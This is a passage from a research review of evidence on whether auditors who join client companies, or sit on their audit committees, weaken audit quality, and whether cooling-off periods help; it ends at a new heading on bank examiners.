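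Companies that choose to hire from their auditor also differ from other companies. Baber and colleagues note that, in the larger sample that Geiger and colleagues used to study share prices, they were younger and more profitable, and had better growth prospects. This could make direct hires look worse than they are, because the modified Jones model counts growth in credit sales as a possible sign of manipulated earnings. In the 2002 draft, sales in the year of the hire grew by an amount equal to 35 per cent of assets at companies with direct hires, and 24 per cent at the matched companies. Geiger and colleagues reported that this difference was not significant, but it was close to significant and could explain some of the gap in accruals.

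The auditors' own choices may bias the results in the opposite direction. An auditor who knows that a client's accounts are unreliable will probably turn down the job of signing them. Companies that hire their auditor may therefore have had cleaner accounts to begin with, which would hide any harm the hire did later. Researchers can allow for company size, industry and growth, but they can't see what the auditor knew when accepting the job.

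The studies also cover a wider group of people than the law does. The waiting period applies to those who worked on the client's audit, but Bird and colleagues point out that the research does not distinguish them from others from the same firm. An auditor from the Chicago office may never have met the team that audits a client in Texas, or seen its audit plan. Most companies do not reveal whether a new finance chief worked on their audit. Baber and colleagues studied 62 direct hires and could confirm only 24 who had been on the audit team or worked in the same office.

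Mixing the two kinds of hire could hide a real effect. If those 24 people raised their companies' abnormal accruals by 5 points and the other 38 had no effect, the average across all 62 would rise by only about 2 points, which a study of this size would very likely miss. The dilution may be less severe, since Imhoff found in 1978 that about four in five auditors who joined a client had worked on its audit. But his figures covered audit staff in general, most of whom did not become finance chiefs.

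Studying hires from the audit team separately from other hires from the same firm would also help to show why direct hires matter, if they do. Team members know the current audit plan, while others at the firm know only its general methods. If accounts got worse only after hires from the team, that would suggest inside knowledge or close friendships were the cause, and a waiting period would make sense. If accounts got worse after any hire from the firm, the cause would more likely be a shared way of thinking or respect for a former partner, neither of which fades within a year.

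Menon and Williams, in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (2004), and Lennox found the more worrying results, and they did not limit their samples to people who had just left the audit firm. This hints that a recent departure is not the main issue. If fresh knowledge and close friendships caused most of the damage, direct hires should show the clearest signs of it.

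## Former auditors in executive posts years after leaving

Many companies have a senior executive who left the company's audit firm long ago, and a cooling-off period has no effect on someone who left ten years ago. According to Cohn's *Big Four alumni can bias auditors*, about a third of the biggest American companies had a top executive from their auditor before the scandals of the early 2000s. But Geiger, Lennox and North found that only about one in sixteen new finance officers had come directly from their company's auditor, so most ties between executives and auditors are probably old.

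Signs of harm are clearer in studies that include executives who left the audit firm years earlier than in studies of auditors who moved straight to a client, as Bird and colleagues noticed when they reviewed earlier research. This is puzzling, because friendships and knowledge of the audit plan should matter most just after the move.

### Former partners and reported profit

In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams report that companies whose officers or directors included a former partner of their current auditor had larger abnormal accruals than other companies in 1998 and 1999. This was true both of the accruals' absolute size and when the plus and minus signs were kept. The direct-hire studies had disagreed about which of the two measures was higher. Together, the two results mean that accruals at companies with former partners were further from what the model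 predicts, on average in the direction that raises profits.

The researchers controlled for other factors that plausibly affect abnormal accruals. They also accounted for company performance, because an honest company can show high abnormal accruals in a very good year. If successful companies are also better at attracting former partners to their boards, the partners will seem to cause high accruals that actually result from the companies' success.

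To check whether the companies' success explained the result, Menon and Williams built a second comparison group of companies with similar performance. In an invented example, a company with a former partner on its board earns a profit of 15 per cent of its assets and has abnormal accruals of 4 per cent. Another company, with no such partner, earns 14 per cent and has abnormal accruals of 3 per cent. Most of the first company's 4 per cent probably reflects its good year, and only the remaining percentage point could be related to the partner. The main result held up in this comparison, so the companies' success is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

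Without using the Jones model, they also found that unexpectedly many of the companies with former partners just met stock market analysts' profit forecasts, and unexpectedly few just missed them.

Suppose a company with 20 million shares is heading for earnings of 49 cents a share, and analysts expect 50. It needs another $200,000 of profit, ignoring tax. The finance chief can get this by assuming that slightly more customers will pay their bills. The auditor may well accept the estimate, because $200,000 is small for a company of that size and nobody can prove the estimate wrong. If many companies do this, more of them than expected will just meet analysts' forecasts, and fewer will miss by a cent.

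This evidence fits well with Parlin and Bartlett's experiment, in which auditors set a looser threshold for errors when a former colleague ran the client's accounts. A looser threshold lets through small adjustments of this kind. But companies can also meet forecasts without a lenient auditor. They can persuade analysts to lower the forecasts, and a former audit partner may be good at predicting the final profit and telling analysts in time.

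The bigger problem is that comparing companies in the same two years cannot show whether the former partner's arrival or the aggressive accounting came first. A company with aggressive accounting might invite a former partner onto its board because it expects to need a friend at the audit firm. The partner's arrival would then be a result of the accounting. That would still be worrying, because the company presumably had some reason to think the friendship would help. A company might also have had aggressive accounting for twenty years and appointed the partner for unrelated reasons. Researchers could separate these possibilities by following each company's accruals from before the partner arrived until several years afterwards.

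Menon and Williams also counted officers and directors together, although a finance chief prepares the accounts and a director on the audit committee is supposed to question them. Researchers quoted by the American Accounting Association expect a former partner on the committee to improve the audit. If they are right, the combined figure understates any harm from former partners who become officers.

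Finally, the data predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 1998 an audit firm could sell a client many kinds of consulting that the SEC later banned. A firm that stood to lose both an audit and a large consulting contract had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the client, and a former partner's presence there may have mattered more then than it would now.

### Audit opinions

An audit opinion is a more direct sign of an auditor's leniency than abnormal accruals are, because the auditor decides the opinion, while accruals mostly reflect what the client did. In *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, Lennox (2005) found that companies with an executive who had once worked for their audit firm were significantly more likely than other companies to receive a clean opinion, which is one without a warning or reservation. Bird and colleagues explain that the warnings were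 going-concern opinions.

Lennox counted former audit staff of any rank, whereas Menon and Williams counted only partners. In 71.3 per cent of the ties he identified, an auditor had gone to work for a client. In the rest, which he calls "alma mater" ties, the executive was already at the company when it appointed the executive's old firm as its auditor.

This distinction helps test whether the ties cause the clean opinions. An auditor who has seen a client's books knows whether the company is in trouble, and will probably prefer to join a healthy one. Healthy companies get clean opinions, so companies that hired their own auditors would get more of them even if every auditor were strict. An executive with an alma mater tie joined her company when a different firm audited it, so she could not have learned about its finances from her old firm's audit. Lennox found more clean opinions for these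 companies too, so auditors' inside knowledge of their future employers cannot be the only explanation.

Other kinds of selection are still possible. An audit firm can ask a former employee who is now a company's finance chief frankly about the company's finances, and turn the work down if the answer is worrying. Its clients that employ its former staff would then be financially healthier than its other clients. Or a company that expects a going-concern warning might appoint its finance chief's old firm in the hope of avoiding one. In that case, the tie does weaken the audit, but the company chose the firm for that reason.

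A clean opinion may also reflect a company's sound finances rather than an auditor's leniency, so researchers can check how often companies went bankrupt within a year of receiving one. If bankruptcy was more common among those with affiliated executives, their auditors were probably too generous. If it was not, the auditors may have been right, perhaps because a former auditor knew how to produce convincing evidence that the company could pay its debts.

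### Executives who leave after a bad opinion

Lennox also found that, after a clean opinion, executives with ties to the auditor were significantly less likely to leave their jobs than executives without them. He interprets this to mean that companies value the tie more once it seems to have helped them.

This finding raises a problem for any study that counts old ties. If executives with ties to the auditor tend to stay after a clean opinion and leave after a warning, the remaining ties will be concentrated at companies with clean opinions, even if the ties had no influence on the auditor.

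In a hypothetical group of 200 struggling companies, half have a former auditor as an executive. In each half, the auditor issues 80 clean opinions and 20 warnings, so the tie makes no difference. Over the next year, 5 per cent of the former auditors at companies with clean opinions leave, as do 20 per cent of those at companies with warnings. Their companies replace them with people who have no tie to the auditor. Every company's opinion stays the same the following year.

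| | Companies with a tie | Companies without a tie |
|---|---|---|
| First year: clean opinions | 80 | 80 |
| First year: warnings | 20 | 20 |
| Ties lost after a clean opinion | 4 | |
| Ties lost after a warning | 4 | |
| Second year: clean opinions | 76 | 84 |
| Second year: warnings | 16 | 24 |
| Second year: share with warnings | 17% | 22% |

A researcher who looked only at the second year would find fewer warnings at companies with a tie and might conclude that auditors were lenient. The gap would keep growing if the same thing happened every year. The departure rates are invented, and real companies' opinions change more than this, so the example doesn't show how much of Lennox's result this process could explain. But it would affect a study of long-standing executives much more than a study of new arrivals, who have not yet had time to leave.

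Researchers could avoid the problem by identifying each company's executives at the start of a period and following the company's audit opinions even if those executives left. They would then still count a company among those with a former auditor as an executive if that person left after a warning.

### Bringing the old firm in

An executive's tie to an auditor can also affect which firm gets the audit. Lennox and Park (2007), in *Audit firm appointments, audit firm alumni, and audit committee independence*, started from a 1997 study by Iyer, Bamber and Barefield, which found that former audit staff keep ties with their old firms and are more inclined to send them business if those ties are strong. The most valuable way for a senior officer to do this is to recommend the firm as the company's auditor.

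Lennox and Park found that companies appointed their officers' old firms more often than they appointed the alternatives. If four firms were equally suitable and the finance chief's past made no difference, her old firm would win the audit about a quarter of the time, so a higher rate suggests that her past did matter.

Companies may have reasons other than favouritism to choose an executive's former audit firm. Audit firms specialise, so someone who trained at the firm with the most oil clients is likely to end up at an oil company, which would have good reasons to choose that firm anyway. A finance chief may also recommend her old firm because she knows from experience that it does careful work.

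Lennox and Park also found that companies were less likely to appoint an officer's old firm if their audit committees were more independent of management. This makes the innocent explanations less convincing, because if the old firm were simply the best auditor for an oil company, an independent committee would have no reason to avoid it. The researchers infer that independent committees improve audits by keeping these ties from forming. But such committees may just hold a proper competition for the audit and pay less attention to what any executive wants, in which case they would appoint fewer old firms without having thought about the danger.

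The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later made independent audit committees responsible for choosing the auditor. This should have reduced executives' influence over the choice, although a committee will usually want to hear from the finance chief, who has to work with the auditors. In 2015, Dhaliwal and colleagues returned to the influence of managers with such ties.

The one-year rule does not prevent a company from appointing an executive's old audit firm. Suppose an audit manager leaves her firm and immediately becomes finance chief of a company that a rival firm audits. Six months later, the company replaces the rival with her old firm. The waiting period does not apply to her because she never worked on this company's audit, so her old firm can start immediately as long as she has no remaining financial ties to it. She may know the new audit team personally. By Lennox's count, more than a quarter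 of all ties came from appointments of an executive's old firm.

A finance chief who left the audit firm years ago does not know the plan for her own company's audit, because it was written after she left, but she knows the firm's general methods and its people. If alma mater ties are associated with more clean opinions, as Lennox found, then the effect cannot depend on knowing a specific audit plan.

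### Auditors who were asked to judge a former colleague

Experiments avoid most of these problems with cause and effect. The researcher randomly assigns some auditors to deal with a former colleague, so neither the auditor nor the company can choose. But the client is fictional, so the auditors don't risk losing a real audit fee and won't meet the finance chief socially afterwards.

*The alumni effect and professional skepticism* (Favere-Marchesi and Emby, 2018) describes an experiment in which managers at the Big Four, the world's four largest accounting firms, considered whether to accept a client's position on a hypothetical accounting question. When the client's finance chief was a former colleague from the manager's own firm, 76 per cent of the managers were inclined to accept his position, compared with 44 per cent when he was not. The effect appeared even when he had left the firm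 two years earlier.

An experiment with about 40 managers in each group would usually detect a gap as large as 32 percentage points. The differences in accruals examined in studies of direct hires are harder to detect, because they are small and accruals vary a great deal from company to company. This is one reason to take the experiment seriously, even though it used an invented case.

The managers had never met this finance chief, so their response cannot have come from affection for him or memories of working under him. Their connection to him was that they had trained at the same firm. This matters for a waiting period because that connection remains even after former colleagues drift apart.

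Whether the managers did anything wrong is less clear. Favere-Marchesi and Emby accept that their result can be read as a loss of scepticism, but they also measured the auditors' confidence in the finance chief's position. CPA Practice Advisor quotes their conclusion that the finance chief's credibility as a source also played a part. An auditor who knows how thoroughly her firm trains people in difficult accounting questions might sensibly give more weight to the opinion of someone with that training. If that opinion is well founded, accepting it more readily would make the audit quicker without making it worse.

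An experiment could also vary how good the finance chief's argument is, to separate sensible trust from blind trust. Managers who trusted a former colleague for sensible reasons would still reject a bad argument from him. If managers accepted his bad arguments as readily as his good ones, they would be relying on their shared background instead of the evidence.

Favere-Marchesi and Emby urge regulators to adopt a stronger cooling-off period that covers more management posts. Favere-Marchesi has said that one or two years is obviously not enough, and that five or ten might be. Their experiment supports the claim that one or two years is too short, if the aim of the wait is to stop auditors from giving special weight to former colleagues. It doesn't support any particular longer period, because it gives no evidence that the effect would disappear after five years, or at all. If the effect comes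 from having trained at the same firm, no wait of reasonable length will remove it, and a ten-year wait would be close to a ban for most careers. In that case, regulators would do better to change how the audit team works, for example by having someone from outside the firm review the team's decisions on the most doubtful questions.

### When the former colleague pushes

Bhattacharjee and Brown, in *The Impact of Management Alumni Affiliation and Persuasion Tactics*, tested how far this sympathy goes. They used social identity theory, which holds that people see themselves partly as members of groups and tend to favour fellow members, even strangers. They asked auditors to judge a client's internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. The researchers varied whether the client's manager had once worked at the auditor's firm and whether the manager used a persuasion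 tactic on the auditor.

When the manager used no persuasion tactic, the auditors identified more with an alumnus of their own firm than with an outsider, as the theory predicts. They became more wary when an alumnus tried to persuade them. Brown told the radio station KWBU (2022) that auditors then paid more careful attention.

The two experiments are compatible. In Favere-Marchesi and Emby's case, the finance chief had a position on an accounting question, as finance chiefs usually do, and the managers tended to go along with it. But a visible attempt to influence auditors reminds them that this member of their group now works for the client. If that is right, former auditors who don't seem to be trying to influence the audit probably have the most influence on it.

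The people Daoust and Malsch interviewed influenced audits both openly and quietly, and became more confrontational when gentler methods failed. One described arguing vigorously with auditors who insisted on checking all of the company's revenue, although it sent each client one simple invoice a week. Two others persuaded the auditors to change their calculation of an accounting misstatement. Some pressed the audit team for progress almost every day. If Bhattacharjee and Brown are right, such open pressure may put auditors on their guard. Other influence would have been harder to notice. One interviewee, who had run the audit before he joined the client, agreed with the audit partner to keep training his successor on the audit.

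An auditor trained by the client to test its accounts will find it hard to think of the tests that the client would rather avoid. To the auditor, such training would look like help from someone who knew the job, and some of it certainly was. Even the two interviewees who disputed the misstatement may have been right.

Much of former auditors' influence on audits comes from having worked as an auditor, at whichever firm. One interviewee said her colleagues without audit experience didn't know they were allowed to refuse an auditor's request, which anyone who has worked as an auditor knows. Studies that compare executives from the company's own auditor with executives from other audit firms will miss this influence, because both groups have it. A waiting period doesn't address it either.

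### Why older ties might look worse

The simplest explanation for the puzzle is that old ties are no worse than recent ones, and researchers have just had more old ties to study. With 116 companies in each group, the 2002 draft by Geiger and colleagues could reliably detect a difference in abnormal accruals only if it was at least about 3.4 per cent of assets. If accruals varied as much in a study of 500 companies with ties and 1,000 without, that study could detect a difference of about 1.4 per cent. The same 2 per cent effect would then show up clearly in the larger study but usually not in the smaller one. Menon and Williams will not have had the full benefit of a larger sample, because former partners are much scarcer than former audit staff in general.

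To show that old ties are worse than recent ones, researchers would have to compare the two in the same sample. Dowdell and Krishnan did this for finance chiefs, and Kotb and colleagues report that they found the same level of accruals in both groups. If so, old ties may only seem worse because the effect is easier to see in larger samples, and a year's delay may not reduce it.

Rank may explain some of the difference. Menon and Williams studied former partners, while the direct hires included managers who had never been partners. Partners direct juniors and decide who gets promoted, so people at the firm may still defer to a partner who has left. Daoust and Malsch's interviewees kept some of their old standing even though most were not executives. They saw only the audit managers as their equals and took little notice of the juniors' arguments. A former partner who is now a chief executive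 would presumably have far more standing.

If rank is what matters, then among direct hires, companies with former partners should have worse accounts than companies with former managers. The American rule would then be aimed at the wrong people, since it treats a partner much like anyone else with more than ten hours on the audit. Europe's longer wait for partners would be better, though two years might still be too short. But rank can't be the whole explanation, because Lennox found more clean opinions at companies whose executives had worked at the audit firm, whatever their rank there.

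A lasting loyalty to the firm would explain why old ties matter at all. The study by Iyer, Bamber and Barefield is evidence that former staff remain loyal, and the 2018 experiments suggest that current auditors are loyal to them in return. Loyalty alone does not explain why the effect should be stronger for old ties, unless it grows with time, which it has no obvious reason to do. It may, however, make the effect fade much more slowly than outsiders assume. The bankers and analysts in Imhoff's 1978 survey stopped worrying about a former audit supervisor after 18 months, but Favere-Marchesi and Emby still found a large effect on auditors after two years. A waiting period could therefore reassure investors before the auditors' behaviour had changed much.

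The executive's own need for a lenient audit also grows over time. A finance chief who has just arrived can blame bad figures on her predecessor, so she has little reason to hide them. Five years later, bad figures are the result of her own decisions and may hurt her bonus and reputation. The studies of direct hires looked mostly at the years immediately around the appointment, so they could easily have missed trouble that came later. If this account is right, a cooling-off period would only postpone the trouble, and the audit firm should be most careful several years after the move, when the Independence Standards Board's extra review would have ended.

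People may also be more alert to a direct hire. The whole audit team knows when last year's audit manager is this year's controller, but they are unlikely to think about a finance chief who left the same firm twelve years ago. Bhattacharjee and Brown's result somewhat supports this explanation, because auditors became more careful when a former colleague's behaviour reminded them of the risk. If awareness protects the audit, the safeguards the Board chose in 2000 were more useful than they seemed, and firms could extend them to old ties by keeping a list of former staff in senior posts at their clients.

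Selection could produce the puzzle even if neither recent nor old ties affected the audit. Auditors probably choose to join clients whose accounts they trust, so direct hires look harmless or even beneficial. What they know about the accounts goes out of date as the company changes its products and managers, and after ten years the company is no more likely than any other to have clean accounts. Executives whose companies received warnings from the auditor may also have left, as in the invented example above, which makes the remaining ties look like a cause of clean opinions. Menon and Williams's finding is the hardest to reconcile with selection, which would have to explain why companies with former partners have worse accruals than others, not just average ones.

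If selection does hide real harm among direct hires, the case for the one-year wait is stronger than it appears from studies of those hires. All the other explanations weaken that case except greater alertness, which at most shows that safeguards can provide some of the same protection as the wait.

The evidence that old ties harm audits is strong enough to cause concern but too weak to justify legislation. The two main findings rest on different measures, so a flaw in one measure is less likely to explain both, and experiments show that auditors treat former colleagues differently. This evidence does not establish how often that treatment leads to wrong accounts. It also does not undermine the best argument for the one-year wait, which is that a new executive should not know the current audit plan. Neither old ties nor alma mater ties would cause that problem.

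Few of the rules apply to someone who left the audit firm long ago, apart from the requirements to cut financial ties and the general tests of independence. Even Australia's limit on employing several former partners ends after five years. A company that repeatedly hired its finance chiefs from its auditor, as Waste Management did, could comply with every waiting period and still have the same people in charge.

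## Former partners on audit committees and alumni in junior posts

Most evidence of harm from ties to an auditor is about executives, who prepare the accounts and can gain from making them look good. Audit firm alumni also sit on audit committees, which oversee the accounts, and work in junior accounting jobs with little say over them. American researchers who studied these two groups mostly found the ties harmless, and some found that they were associated with better audits.

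### The three-year rule for directors

A retired Big Four partner is an obvious candidate for an audit committee, because companies want at least one member who understands accounting. Sometimes the partner's old firm is also the company's auditor. The one-year rule covers directors, but the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ require a three-year wait before such a partner can count as an independent director (Christensen, Omer and colleagues, 2019, *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*).

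Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be independent, so this rule in effect keeps the auditor's recent partners off the committee for three years. The lead partner in the earlier example finished her last audit in March 2025. The American one-year rule alone would let her join the audit committee in March 2026. If the company's shares trade on either exchange, she would have to wait until 2028, which is longer than the EU's two-year bar on such seats.

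This is a little odd, since she could become the company's finance chief and prepare its accounts two years before she could join the audit committee that oversees them. One defence of the rule is that the committee chooses the auditor and can dismiss it, so outsiders may expect its members not to favour any firm.

### Whether former partners protect their old firm

Christensen and colleagues studied American companies that the Big Four audited between 2004 and 2012. The sample contained 4,906 companies, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*. It covered 22,840 company-years, each representing one company's accounts for one year. In 6 per cent of company-years, the audit committee included a former partner of the company's current auditor. In 13 per cent, it included a former partner of another Big Four firm. Former partners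 of other firms are a useful comparison because they know just as much about auditing but have no tie to the company's auditor.

Companies with any former partner on the audit committee tended to be larger and more profitable, and such companies may have better accounts anyway. The researchers dealt with this by entropy balancing, which reweights the comparison companies until their average assets, debt, growth and other characteristics match those of the companies being studied. If companies with a former partner of the auditor have more assets on average, for example, the method gives large comparison companies more weight. The researchers also allowed for chief executives and finance chiefs who were former partners of the auditor, to avoid mistaking an executive's influence for the committee's.

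They looked at whether the company dismissed its auditor the next year, and whether it later had to correct the year's accounts. They also looked for cases where the auditor had approved the company's internal controls for a year whose accounts later needed correcting, which suggests that somebody missed a serious weakness.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change in odds with a former partner of the auditor on the committee | Implied rate |
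|---|---|---|---|
| Company dismisses its auditor the next year | 3% | −35% | 2% |
| Company later corrects the accounts | 16% | −21% | 13% |
| Serious weakness in controls comes to light late | 13% | −26% | 10% |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column applies each change to the sample average.

Former partners therefore seem to protect their old firm's position. Some of this may be a general preference for keeping the same auditor, because committees chaired by a former partner of any Big Four firm were less likely to dismiss the auditor. The researchers found no sign that this loyalty harmed clients. Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the committee paid about 3 per cent less for their audits. Their auditors also finished about 1 per cent sooner, a difference of less than a day. Going-concern opinions, where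 Lennox had found signs of leniency towards executives, were about equally common with or without such a member.

The difference in dismissals is too small to explain much of the three-point gap in corrections. A company that stays loyal to its auditor may make fewer corrections even if its accounts are no better, because a new auditor might have found errors that the old one missed. But at one percentage point a year, about three fewer companies in every hundred would change auditors over three years. To account for the gap, the new auditor would have had to find an error at nearly all of them.

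### How strong the committee evidence is

Christensen and colleagues argue that a former partner knows the audit firm's methods and vocabulary, which helps the committee and the auditors talk to each other and choose the right tests. In a survey of 46 audit committee members, they found that the three most important factors in judging an auditor all concerned communication.

They also used audit fees as a rough measure of auditors' effort, and found that higher fees went with a larger drop in misstatements when the committee included a former partner of the auditor. They took this as evidence that such partners make the auditors' effort more effective, but it could equally mean that former partners mainly help large companies, which pay the highest fees. By the study's estimates, the benefit disappears at companies that pay about $500,000 for their audit; the average in the sample was $1.4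 million.

The claim that the tie itself helps depends on the comparison with former partners of other firms. The researchers found no significant effect for those partners, but the estimate is so imprecise that their benefit could be as large as that of the auditor's own former partners. The unadjusted figures give the claim some support. Companies later corrected their accounts for 13 per cent of the years in which the committee included a former partner of the auditor but none from another firm, and for 16 per cent of the years in which the reverse was true.

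The results are also less certain than they look, because the researchers did not adjust their margins of error for repeated data from the same company. Each company appears almost five times on average, and one accounting error can affect several years in a row. The finding about late discovery of weak controls adds little, because a company could count as late only if it had also corrected its accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, paid for the research. Wong, one of the researchers, described the result more cautiously to the business school than in the paper, saying that "audit quality is no different than other companies".

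Earlier American studies had similar results. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to report on their internal controls. In *Former Audit Partners on the Audit Committee and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Naiker and Sharma (2009) found fewer reported deficiencies at companies with former audit partners on the committee. Companies may report few deficiencies because their controls are good or because they hide problems. Naiker and Sharma looked at situations in which managers might want to hide a deficiency and found no sign that the auditor's former partners let them. They also found lower abnormal accruals at these companies. This is useful support because abnormal accruals don't depend on anyone discovering or reporting a problem, and a lax audit should increase them.

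In their study, however, former partners of other audit firms were also associated with fewer deficiencies. This suggests that auditing experience at any firm helps, and that the tie to the company's own auditor explains less of the difference.

### Consulting work and retirement pay

A former partner on the audit committee could reward the old firm with consulting contracts and other non-audit work, which the committee has to approve. Naiker, Sharma and another co-author found in *Do Former Audit Firm Partners on Audit Committees Procure Greater Non-Audit Services* (2013) that companies with former partners on the committee bought less of this work from their auditor, and that purchases fell significantly after a former partner joined. The drop after a former partner joined is better evidence than a comparison of different companies, but a company tightening its oversight may appoint a former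 partner and cut consulting at the same time.

*Do Alma Mater Ties Between the Auditor and Audit Committee Affect Audit Quality* (Sharma, Singh and Patel, 2022) found the opposite in New Zealand. Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the audit committee bought more non-audit work from that firm, and the link grew stronger the longer the person had served. The Australian National University (ANU), where Singh teaches, says the old firm earned an average of 77 per cent more revenue. When companies had such a partner and also bought a lot of non-audit work, their abnormal accruals were higher and their auditors were less likely to qualify their opinions.

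Money is the most likely reason for the difference. Singh explains that audit firms in the region pushed partners to retire in their fifties and often gave them payments for life that depended on the firm's profits. A retired partner who receives such payments earns more if the old firm sells more consulting. American rules against such financial ties and many kinds of consulting largely remove this motive and leave a friendly committee with less consulting work to give the firm.

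If that explanation is right, the rule about cutting financial ties matters more here than any waiting period. A profit-linked payment for life gives a retired partner the same reason to favour the firm after ten years as after one. The explanation also fits HIH, whose chairman sat on the audit committee while still receiving benefits from Arthur Andersen. But New Zealand is a small market with about 180 listed companies and little risk of lawsuits, so the payments may not be the only cause.

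A Chinese study also found worse audits where auditors and audit committee members had social ties, including having studied at the same place. Christensen and colleagues point out that the Big Four audited only 6 per cent of that sample, and that the study found no such effect among Big Four clients.

### Do these findings undermine the three-year rule?

Naiker and Sharma concluded that the exchanges' three-year rule "may be unwarranted" and asked regulators to reconsider it. The 2013 follow-up reached a similar conclusion, and Christensen and colleagues warned that waiting periods could delay people who would improve audits.

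Their own results are weak evidence for a shorter wait. They studied 2004 to 2012, when the rule was already in force, so most of the former partners in their sample had presumably been away from the audit firm for at least three years. The good results may not hold for partners who left only a year earlier. The researchers also could not tell which partners had led the audit of the company whose committee they later joined, and those are the people a waiting period most needs to cover.

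To test the rule, researchers would need to compare committee members who joined soon after leaving the auditor with others who waited. Directors appointed before the exchanges changed their rules could provide some cases. So far, the studies give good reason to welcome the auditor's former partners onto audit committees eventually, but little guidance on how long they should wait.

### Former auditors in junior accounting jobs

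Companies hire far more former auditors into ordinary accounting jobs than into executive posts. The one-year rule does not apply to most of these jobs. Bird and colleagues were the first to study these hires on a large scale. They used professional networking sites to collect the career histories of more than 63,000 people who had worked for an audit firm and then held accounting jobs at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies. The data cover 2009 to 2013 and exclude utilities and financial companies.

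For each company, they calculated an alumni rate:

alumni rate = accounting staff who once worked for the company's current auditor ÷ accounting staff who once worked for any audit firm

Suppose KPMG audits a company whose accounting staff include 40 former auditors, 10 of them from KPMG. The alumni rate is 25 per cent, close to the sample average of 22.7 per cent. The rate is the share of a company's former auditors who came from its current audit firm, regardless of how many it employs. This measure is sensible because former auditors have similar training, so comparing companies with high and low rates should mostly reflect the tie to the auditor.

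Bird and colleagues found that companies with higher alumni rates had fewer misstatements. One standard deviation in the alumni rate was about 20 percentage points, which in the example would mean that eight more of the 40 former auditors came from KPMG instead of a rival. A rise of that size went with a 5.5-point lower chance of a misstatement, a reduction of about a third from the average of 16.7 per cent. Abnormal accruals were also lower, by 0.4 per cent of assets, against an average of a little under 5 per cent.

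A third fewer misstatements is a surprisingly large effect for a change in where eight people trained. The result for misstatements was weaker when the researchers also allowed for board features such as size and independence, although this cut the sample from 4,653 company-years to 1,536. The link was stronger at companies with a lot of debt, where managers have more reason to distort the figures, and almost absent at companies with little debt.

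The study is a September 2015 draft, and no journal version seems to have appeared. Findings can change between draft and publication, as when Geiger and colleagues reversed their main conclusion, so the exact size of this effect is best treated with some caution.

### The split by rank

Bird and colleagues then calculated separate alumni rates for three ranks.

| Rank | Typical jobs | Change in chance of misstatement | Abnormal accruals |
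|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Staff accountant, accounting analyst | 2.6 points lower | Lower |
| Middle management | Accounting manager, assistant controller | 3.1 points lower | No clear difference |
| Upper management | Controller, treasurer | No clear difference | Slightly lower, but uncertain |

Each change in the table goes with a rise of one standard deviation in that rank's alumni rate.

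Bird explains the pattern in FEI Daily's *auditors can still be your friend with benefits* by saying that "it's only at the higher level you can manipulate things". A staff accountant who prepares invoices for the auditors to check knows what evidence they will want, but usually has no authority to change an estimate or negotiate an accounting method.

The table only partly supports this. Middle managers have more power than staff accountants, yet the drop in misstatements was at least as large for them. Upper managers have the most power, and their ties were not associated with worse accounts on either measure. The results suggest that the benefit fades among upper managers. This is compatible with Bird's explanation but doesn't show that senior alumni do harm.

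In an experiment reported in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Earley, Kuselias and MacKenzie (2024) found that inexperienced auditors collected more evidence when they dealt with a former member of their firm. The effect reversed when the auditors were mentally exhausted, because they relied on the relationship and stopped collecting evidence too early. Audit staff often work long hours in the months after companies close their books, so this harmful effect may be common. An audit firm could reduce the risk by supervising tired juniors more closely, whether or not the client employs the firm's alumni.

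### Do good companies attract alumni?

As with executives, the main alternative explanation is that good companies attract former auditors. For example, a retired partner with a reputation to protect will avoid the board of a company with doubtful accounts.

The alumni rate deals with the simplest form of this problem, because it does not rise when a well-run company attracts former auditors from every firm equally. But auditors know more about their own firm's clients than about other companies. If they use that knowledge to join the best clients, those companies will have both high alumni rates and good accounts, even if the tie has no effect.

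Bird and colleagues tested this with companies that changed auditors. Suppose a company replaces KPMG with Deloitte. If former KPMG staff joined because the accounts were good, a high share of them should still be associated with good accounts after the change. If the tie to the current auditor matters, the quality of the accounts should now vary with the share of former Deloitte staff rather than former KPMG staff.

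The researchers found no significant link with the old auditor's alumni after the change, and a weak link with the new auditor's. They took this as evidence against the rival explanation, but the test does little to rule it out because it had only 103 cases for misstatements and 95 for accruals. The margin of error for the old auditor's alumni easily includes the effect found in the main study. For accruals, the estimated benefit from the old auditor's alumni was more than twice as large as in the main study, and was not significant only because the sample was so small.

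Christensen and colleagues deal with part of the problem in a different way. Entropy balancing removes differences in size, profit, debt and other things that researchers can measure, but it can't account for what a retired partner learned about a company from colleagues at the old firm. Comparing these partners with partners from other firms doesn't solve this either, since partners from other firms lack that private knowledge. Following each company from before the partner's appointment, as the 2013 study did for consulting work, would again be a better test.

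### Why these ties might differ from executives' ties

Audit committee members and junior staff have less reason than executives to want false accounts, or less ability to produce them. A committee member is accountable for the accuracy of the accounts and faces a growing risk of being sued if they are wrong. She may trust her old firm too much, but she and the auditors both want the accounts to be accurate. Junior staff can also have bonuses or shares that reward higher profits, but these are usually smaller, and junior staff seldom decide which figures go into the accounts.

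But both studies also found favourable results for executives. Christensen and colleagues found that companies whose chief executive or finance chief was a former partner of the auditor had 56 per cent lower odds of a misstatement. The odds were 48 per cent lower when the executive had been a partner at another Big Four firm, so most of the benefit may come from the executives' training. Bird and colleagues found lower abnormal accruals where the finance chief had once worked for the auditor. In 2015, Dhaliwal and colleagues found no consistent evidence that managers' ties had weakened auditors' independence since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

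The period studied may therefore matter as much as the job. Studies by Lennox and by Menon and Williams found signs of harm in data from the 1990s, while the favourable results come from 2004 onwards. The reforms of 2002 may have made executives' ties safer too. To separate the effect of the job from that of the reforms, researchers would have to compare directors with executives before and after 2002, using the same measures.

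## Bank examiners, rating analysts and regulators who hope for industry jobs

An auditor who hopes to work for a client may go easy on it, but this is hard to detect from company accounts because outsiders seldom learn who on the audit team accepted a doubtful figure. By contrast, researchers can often link a credit rating or a court case to a named person, find out where that person worked next, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed.

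### Rewards for leniency and rewards for skill

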